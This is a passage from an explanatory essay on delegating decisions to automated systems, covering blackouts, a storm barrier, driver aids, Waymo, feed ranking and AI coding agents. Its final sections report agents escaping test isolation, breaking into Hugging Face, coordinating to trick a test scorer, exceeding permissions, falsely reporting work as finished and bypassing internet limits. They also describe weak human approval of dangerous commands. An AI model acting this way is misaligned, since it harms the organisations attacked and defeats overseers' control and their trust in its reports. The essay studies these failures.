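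At about 4:06 p.m. a relay disconnected another major line because its heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. Similar disconnections followed elsewhere. The cascade reached its fastest stage at 4:10 p.m. and had nearly ended by 4:13.

The task force concluded that the operators could probably have prevented the blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the 4:06 trip. They had plenty of time to do this, but because the alarm had failed, they didn't know they needed to act. The automatic relays then spread the blackout, but they also protected the equipment. Little had burned out, so most power plants could restart within a day or two.

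### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because grid voltage was too high, a failure that load shedding was not built to stop. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of this kind in Europe.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it. That morning, operators calmed two episodes of swinging power flows partly by reducing the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. They also disconnected some reactors because the voltage dipped during the swings.

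At 12:32:57 a plant connection near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation along with equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later, relays protecting other plants from high voltage disconnected 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. According to a passage of the final report reprinted in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spanish voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds.

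Automatic load shedding began cutting off customers as the frequency fell. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it worked correctly on the high-voltage grid. But cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage, and the expert panel found that shedding could not stop this kind of collapse. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

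Delegating more of the voltage control to machines would probably have helped. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was still unconnected at 12:32, when it was too late to use it. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. The panel wants generators to respond to voltage automatically. It also wants better relay settings, because many plants' settings diverged from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Perrow might object that more automatic controls will interact in new ways, but manual switching had already failed to connect all the reactors in time.

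### A storm barrier that closes itself

The Maeslant barrier, finished in 1997, protects Rotterdam and the land around it from North Sea storms. Its two floating gates, each about 210 metres long, swing across the shipping channel and sink to the bottom. A computer controls when they close, normally shutting them if it predicts that the water at Rotterdam will rise to 3 metres above the Dutch reference level.

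The designers gave the decision to a computer because they judged people less reliable. A person would have to decide perhaps once in ten years, possibly at night in a storm, and under pressure not to close Europe's largest port for a false alarm. This is the kind of rare emergency Bainbridge described, in which the operator has had almost no practice. Staff still watch the system and can take over if it fails.

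The target was at most one failure in 1,000 attempts to close. In the mid-2000s, a new analysis of the parts, software and procedures put the chance of failure at about 1 in 10. Improvements lowered the estimate to about 1 in 100, the figure the Dutch authorities now use to plan flood defences. The computer may still have been a better choice than people, whose failure rate nobody measured.

By the end of 2023 the barrier had closed successfully in three storms. It closed in November 2007, at a threshold that managers had lowered for that season, and again in January 2018. In December 2023 it closed because the forecast had reached the normal threshold of 3 metres for the first time. Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a barrier that failed once in ten attempts would have a 73% chance of the same record. The yearly test closures add evidence, but mostly in calm weather.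 Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without a failure.

The barrier is also easier to automate than a grid. Its computer makes one kind of decision, using forecasts that arrive hours ahead, and moving the gates does not set off other machines. A needless closure makes ships wait, but when Knight's software or a Spanish relay acted wrongly, the damage was done before anyone could reverse it.

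### Losses against routine gains

A rough comparison favors automated trading on exchanges. Hendershott and colleagues estimated a saving of 0.8 basis points per trade, which would come to $2.4 billion a year on $30 trillion of trading, close to the American volume around 2010. Knight lost $460 million, less than a fifth of that saving, and much of it went to other traders as profit. The flash crash briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in share values, but most of it came back within the hour. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues thought such events probably do little damage to markets' ability to direct money and risk. However, the saving is uncertain, and nobody knows the chance of a worse crash that does not reverse.

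The crash of 1987 can't be added to this sum, because its share of the losses due to portfolio insurance is unknown.

For grids, the losses are easier to estimate than the gains. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to it. If such a blackout happened once in 20 years, the cost would average at most $500 million a year. In an earlier version of the study, Cicala estimated that market-based dispatch saved about $3 billion a year, but it would be wrong to weigh the two figures against each other, because market-based dispatch did not cause the blackout.

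Automatic protection should be compared with a grid that has no relays or load shedding, but no such grid of any size exists. People could not disconnect a short circuit in a tenth of a second, so without relays a country would need many small, separate grids and would have more frequent local failures. The net benefit of automatic protection is therefore almost certainly very large, though nobody can put a reliable figure on it. The advantage of one relay setting over another, or of automatic over manual voltage control, is less clear, and a single blackout can cost more than years of small savings.

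Even the average loss is hard to estimate. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues studied 15 years of North American blackouts and found that very large ones were far more common than they would be if lines and plants failed independently. When one event can outweigh hundreds of smaller ones, 20 years of records may not include the worst kind, and their average would then be too low.

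## Evidence from road vehicles and recommendation feeds

Road crashes are far more common than large blackouts or market crashes. American police record more than five million a year, so researchers can detect modest changes in risk. They can also compare degrees of delegation on the same roads, because some cars take over the brakes for a moment in a skid, some steer while the driver watches, and some have no driver.

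The programs that choose which posts people see on social media make far more decisions than any car. But harm from those decisions is not recorded the way car crashes are, so there is much less evidence about these programs.

### A car that corrects a skid

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. If the back of the car starts to slide out, the system brakes a single wheel to bring the car back into line, and it may also cut engine power. A driver cannot brake one wheel alone, because the pedal brakes all the wheels together. The system acts without the driver's approval, and often without the driver noticing. The United States has required it on all new cars and light trucks since the 2012 model year.

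Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared each model's last years without electronic stability control with its first years with it. Fatal rollovers of cars fell from 353 to 98. Crashes where the system could hardly have helped, such as those where another vehicle hit the car from behind, fell from 1,437 to 986. In the formula used earlier for envelope protection, T = 98/353 = 0.28 and U = 986/1,437 = 0.69, so the effect (1 − T/U) is about 60%.

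Fatal single-vehicle crashes overall, excluding those involving pedestrians or cyclists, fell by 38% for cars and 56% for pickups, vans and SUVs. Fatal crashes between vehicles in which the driver was at fault fell by 16%. Kahane found no clear effect on crashes that killed pedestrians or cyclists. That makes the other results more believable, because drivers who hit a pedestrian have seldom lost control first. If the reductions had come from newer cars having more careful owners, those deaths should have fallen too.

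Less serious crashes show a similar pattern. *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) used police-reported crashes of every severity from 2013 to 2015 and found that the system cut the risk of a single-vehicle rollover by 48%.

### Cars that steer while the driver watches

Ford's BlueCruise and similar systems, which the industry calls partial automation, keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, a kind of job that produces automation complacency.

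The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, has looked for a safety benefit and found little. IIHS (2024) described its researcher Jessica Cicchino's study of crashes between 2013 and 2022. The table gives her results for the Nissan Rogue, measured against Rogues with no crash-avoidance features.

| Equipment | Change in crashes into the vehicle ahead |
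| --- | --- |
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | −49% |
| The same, plus cruise control that keeps its distance | −54% |
| Partial automation | −62% |

Vehicles with partial automation crashed less often than those with only the other features, but better headlights, or the sort of person who buys the better-equipped version, may explain the gap. Cicchino found the same advantage on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system, and the largest differences in the dark. Rogues with partial automation were also more likely to have decent headlights. Insurance claims for the same models showed no additional benefit from partial automation.

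These studies could have missed a modest benefit. Neither the crash records nor the claims showed whether the system was on at the time, and most owners use it only occasionally. The cars were also five to eleven years old by 2024. David Harkey, the institute's president, compared partial automation to power windows in 2024, but in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), he said that it can have a safety benefit. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, his colleague Jessica Jermakian still saw no such benefit and said that people using these systems are more likely to be distracted. Federal investigators concluded that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

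Automatic emergency braking monitors the driver and acts only if the driver fails to brake. It roughly halves crashes into the vehicle ahead. Partial automation reverses these roles by making the driver monitor the machine. Who does the monitoring seems to matter more than how much of the driving is automated, because fully self-driving taxis have a very good record.

### Taxis without a driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and the next, in 2025, covered 56.7 million (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026). In the later study, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, which eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running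 Out* puts at 96%.

Waymo also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results. The main independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's newest figures, published in September 2026, run to the end of June.

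| Comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo and Swiss Re, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
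| Waymo, September 2026 | Over 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries |

The rows overlap, since the later comparisons include most of the earlier miles, so they amount to much less than five separate confirmations.

Researchers build the human benchmark by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same cities. They leave out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the years the published studies cover. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

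Crash rates for human drivers and driverless fleets are hard to compare because people and companies report different things. Drivers in the United States don't report roughly half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those with injuries, while Waymo had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. If human drivers report two crashes per million miles and leave two more unreported, while a driverless fleet has three and reports them all, the fleet's reported crash rate is 50% higher than the human rate even though its actual rate is 25% lower.

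Kusano and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figure. The IIHS result comes from *Rise of the machines*, in which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles and judged that an ordinary person would, or might, have called the police for 22% of them. Those judgements are subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo, the only source for it.

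Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones. This counts against another objection, that robotaxis may brake so abruptly that other cars run into them. It is also easier to beat the average driver than a good one, because the average includes people who are tired, drunk or driving old cars. The claims study partly addressed this by adding a comparison with the newest human-driven cars, and the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%.

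The results may not carry over to new cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

### Why deaths take longer to count

Waymo's September figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the distance in which its cars had about 185. Fatal crashes are far rarer. American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would produce only about three. If a fleet had two, we could conclude almost nothing about whether it was safer than human drivers, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have two or fewer about a third of the time.

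Suppose a fleet has half the human rate of some type of crash. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers, it must drive the distance over which they would have about 20 such crashes. That distance is about 5 million miles for injury crashes and about 1.6 billion miles for fatal crashes, the latter being six times what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

In its figures to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 94%. Its cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 50. That gap is too large to be luck, and deaths have likely fallen as much. This is not certain, because the most extreme crashes often involve high speeds and the benchmark contains no freeway driving.

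### Faults that crash rates miss

Crash statistics leave out most cases in which a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, because the car usually hits nobody. The Austin school district documented 19 such violations, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their software. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

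Waymo issued two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one because its cars drove into closed freeway lanes and the other because they did not respond properly to police directing traffic by hand. The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had already barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

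These faults affect the whole fleet because all the cars run much the same software. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights at the same time and blocked the streets. Human drivers would not have all failed in the same way. Shared software also makes faults easier to fix, since one update reaches every car, though the school-bus update shows that an update may not be enough.

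Only Waymo has this good record. In 2023, a robotaxi run by its competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and Cruise later shut down its robotaxis. Cruise and the other operators never published their full mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's figures show that a driverless taxi can be much safer than a human driver, but not that another company's will be.

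### How a feed ranks posts

Early social networks mostly showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Facebook began ranking posts early on, and Twitter and Instagram followed in 2016. A program now ranks the posts and often adds some from strangers. The companies made this the default without a vote in any parliament and without asking users to approve it, and most people kept it.

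In outline, the program gives each post a score and shows the highest first:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the predicted chance that the user will take an action, such as liking the post or replying to it, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. When Twitter, now X, published part of its code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a picture of a friend's dog and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The picture's score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005, or about 0.12. An insulting post about politics has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores about 0.42. The insulting post ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the dog picture. Predicted complaints lower a post's score, but an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

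### Experiments that changed the feed

In the largest early tests, around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics change the feeds of consenting users. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some of them a newest-first feed on Facebook or Instagram for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later noted that Facebook introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ranked feed used for comparison probably contained less misinformation than usual.

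Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users to rate posts from both their ranked feed and a newest-first feed. Of the political posts, 46% in the ranked feed expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% in the newest-first feed. Users were slightly happier with the ranking's posts overall but did not prefer the political posts it chose. The ranking was based on predictions of what users would react to, which were a poor guide to what they wanted to see.

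Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to run such experiments. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Moving posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content down the feed warmed users' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by a similar amount. Jonathan Stray and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months on more than 9,000 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Partisan hostility fell by only 0.03 standard deviations on average, and well-being did not change. Users spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

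Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American X users to the ranked or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on increased engagement and moved people's views on some issues towards conservative positions. Switching it off for people who already had it did not move their views back, probably because the ranking had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the newest-first feed.

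The experiments clearly show that ranking changes what people see and usually how long they stay. Its effects on hostility are small over days or months, and some studies find none. But the experiments, like the medical trials, miss any effect that reaches everyone, for example if politicians and journalists write angrier posts because those rank higher.

### Harm that can be counted

When a Waymo car injures someone, the company must report it, investigators can study what the sensors recorded, and the injured person knows whom to sue. That gives the company strong reasons to find faults early. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand their testing. A platform, by contrast, can give millions of people a new feed ranking in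 a day.

A platform also learns within days whether the new ranking makes people stay longer, which earns it advertising money. It has no comparable measure of whether people have become more hostile or less well informed. Critics and defenders of feeds disagree about what would count as harm, so when they estimate the net benefit, they dispute what an error is as well as how many the machine makes.

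Even a correction with little downside can come slowly, as it did with Facebook's angry-face reaction. In 2017 the company gave the reaction five times the weight of a like in ranking posts. By 2019 its own data scientists had found that posts with many angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation and abuse, according to internal documents that the *Washington Post* reported in 2021. Facebook lowered the weight in steps and reached zero only in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity on the site did not fall. By contrast, California barred Waymo from freeways over closed-lane incidents in which the company reported no collisions or injuries.

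Because correction is slow, feeds could do great harm for years before anyone established it, or they could be blamed for much more harm than they cause. Slow correction doesn't prove that the harm is large.

The law is also less settled for feeds than for cars. American platforms have broad protection from liability for what their users post, and courts are still deciding how far that protection covers ranking. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover TikTok's recommendations in a case about a child's death. Since 2023 the European Union has required very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. This lets users override the personalized ranking, but the result from X suggests that doing so may not undo the changes it has already caused.

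## First evidence from general AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools to pursue a goal it is given. A defibrillator treats only heart rhythms and a robotaxi only drives, but the same agent can repair a program and plan a trip. Nobody lists its possible actions in advance, so its errors are harder to count than those of a bail algorithm. The evidence so far covers only a few years and comes mostly from software development, and the companies that sell agents produced much of it.

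### Delegating an open-ended task

Joshua Greene asked Conn how to delegate anything to a flexible machine without delegating everything, and the same question applies to AI agents. A programmer may ask an agent to make a program pass a failing test. The agent could correct the program or weaken the test. Either would satisfy the request as worded, so the programmer has delegated that choice as well as the coding.

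One partial answer is to delegate only tasks whose results people can check or undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter limits on an agent that sends e-mails than on one that drafts them. It also points out that a proof a computer can verify requires little trust in its author, while open-ended research requires a lot.

Users seem to make a similar distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students trusted it least when it e-mailed a professor (3.1 on a 5-point scale), and that was also when they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). They were less concerned when it checked the files for a graded assignment, although the stakes were higher, probably because they could verify the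 answer. Some regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated the result a success. The study was small, and only one task involved sending anything, so the reaction may be specific to writing to professors.

### How much people have delegated

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it added to its programs in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of this work Claude led, and both companies sell AI coding tools.

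Independent estimates are lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in 30 million changes by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of recent proposed changes to open-source AI projects. This is a minimum, because many developers who use AI leave no trace of it. Both studies are consistent with Anthropic's figure, since a company that makes a coding agent is likely to use it far more than others do.

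The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how many decisions people have handed over, since a programmer may specify every function or only state a goal. Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, are a closer measure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports that users handed over a whole task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August.

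### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they read plans more closely than single commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

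Anthropic tested the approvals with 1,053 paid professionals during a coding exercise. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate program that judges whether an action is harmful. The table is derived from Anthropic's published totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
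| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing. Testers also caught fewer as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the automation complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993.

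Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Even so, the gap is so large that more careful users probably wouldn't close it.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Claude now acts without approval unless the classifier flags the action, so human-in-the-loop control has become supervisory control. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

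Supervisory control may suit experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupted the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, but frequent interruptions don't show that they notice most of the serious mistakes.

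### More code and less human review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before adding them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

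Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with the output of other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains from adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But developers chose how much to use AI, so a busy month could have caused heavier use rather than the reverse.

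Reviewers could not keep up with the growth in pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People were reviewing more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold, from about 11 of the original 100 to about 99 of the 310.

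The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about security holes or hard-to-maintain code, because those problems can take years to appear. The running cost (K in the net-benefit sum) also rose, as spending on Claude Code went from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

Open-source projects show a less consistent decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI, and that the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Among people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so some of the difference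 reflects who uses agents most. More worryingly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that changes made with AI received less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members.

### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are worth little if nobody uses the resulting software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

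That contrast slightly exaggerates the loss between writing and releasing. The 180% includes agents that work alone. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for those agents, which can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rise by 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

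Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that AI helps to produce and this human work, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally, output at one stage of production is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is the amount of human work, both starting at 1. Doubling the code while the human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but any weights would produce a ceiling of this kind. The company that He and colleagues studied got past the limit partly by doing without human review, so some of its higher output came from skipping a check.

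Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

### Failures that users find hard to notice

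Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds, including exceeding the user's permission and falsely reporting that work was finished. The posts can't show how often agents fail, since people mostly write about unusual or annoying experiences.

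They then presented the failures to 73 experienced users. One of the most common was an agent that kept running without making progress, which wastes money but is rarely dangerous. Participants thought that the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. If they are right, a user's power to stop an agent prevents less harm than one would estimate from average detection rates. In the calculation for overrides, s (the chance that a person stops a wrong action) would be smallest where A (the damage avoided) is largest. But these were users' opinions, and nobody measured which failures they would have noticed.

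*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervision will get worse the longer people use agents. The supervisor is usually the user, who wants the task finished and has to follow a long stream of actions that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. As the agent does more, the user gets less practice at the work and becomes worse at judging it, as Bainbridge warned would happen to factory operators. Companies also train models on people's reactions, so careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that careful users would have rejected.

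The part of this argument about lost skill rests mainly on studies of chatbots and other kinds of automation. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before the requests could have tired them much, so inattention alone may make supervision fail. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion more than their explanation. They recommend pausing at important decisions, rotating supervisors, and practicing without the agent. Anthropic's classifier could leave people more time for such decisions, but it wouldn't preserve their skills.

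### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing its models' hacking skills with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents got around the controls that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another. They also gained access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

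METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

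The incident makes Greene's problem look harder. He worried about assumptions that nobody tells the machine, but spelling out the rule might not have stopped one of the agents. It described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued in order to get the solution.

The failure was also shared among agents. The 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but once one discovered a way to cheat or break in, hundreds could use it within hours. A company that runs many copies of a model can't assume that their mistakes will be independent and average out.

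OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and one team noticed late that month. But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm.

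Anthropic had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In hacking tests, the model's task is to attack something, so the results are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. Agents can still attempt very damaging actions during such work. Anthropic says its classifier stopped Claude from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors inside the company.

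### Pauses and a cancelled release

After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model that had led it. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

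Despite these measures, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests.

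Developers could therefore still take back work they had delegated to an AI agent in 2026, even at some commercial cost. Conditions were favourable because the shelved model had no customers and OpenAI's researchers could work on other things. Withdrawing an agent that already writes most of a company's code would be harder, especially if few of the company's engineers had read that code. Such a company might lack people able to do the job themselves, whom the countries that left the gold standard early still had.

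### Why nobody can yet give a net figure

The studies of benefits count pull requests, commits and releases, but nobody knows how much these are worth to the people who use the software. A 46% increase in pull requests could bring a large benefit or consist mostly of code that somebody will later have to replace. The comparisons also miss effects on all developers, such as a shortage of experienced reviewers in ten years if fewer beginners learn to write code themselves.

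Estimates of harm are weaker still. Companies can disclose only the incidents they detect, and detection can take weeks, as it did in OpenAI's case. A few known break-ins within months show that q, the yearly chance of a common failure, isn't negligible for agents under test. But they don't provide a rate for agents in offices, which have different tasks and safeguards. The worst possible damage, D, also changes with each generation of models, so even a long and accurate record of today's agents could soon be out of date.

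Outsiders have little power to improve these estimates. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour back to the training that may have caused it. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI's consent, whereas air accident investigators can usually require an airline to hand over its records.

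## Arguments that carry this history over to advanced AI

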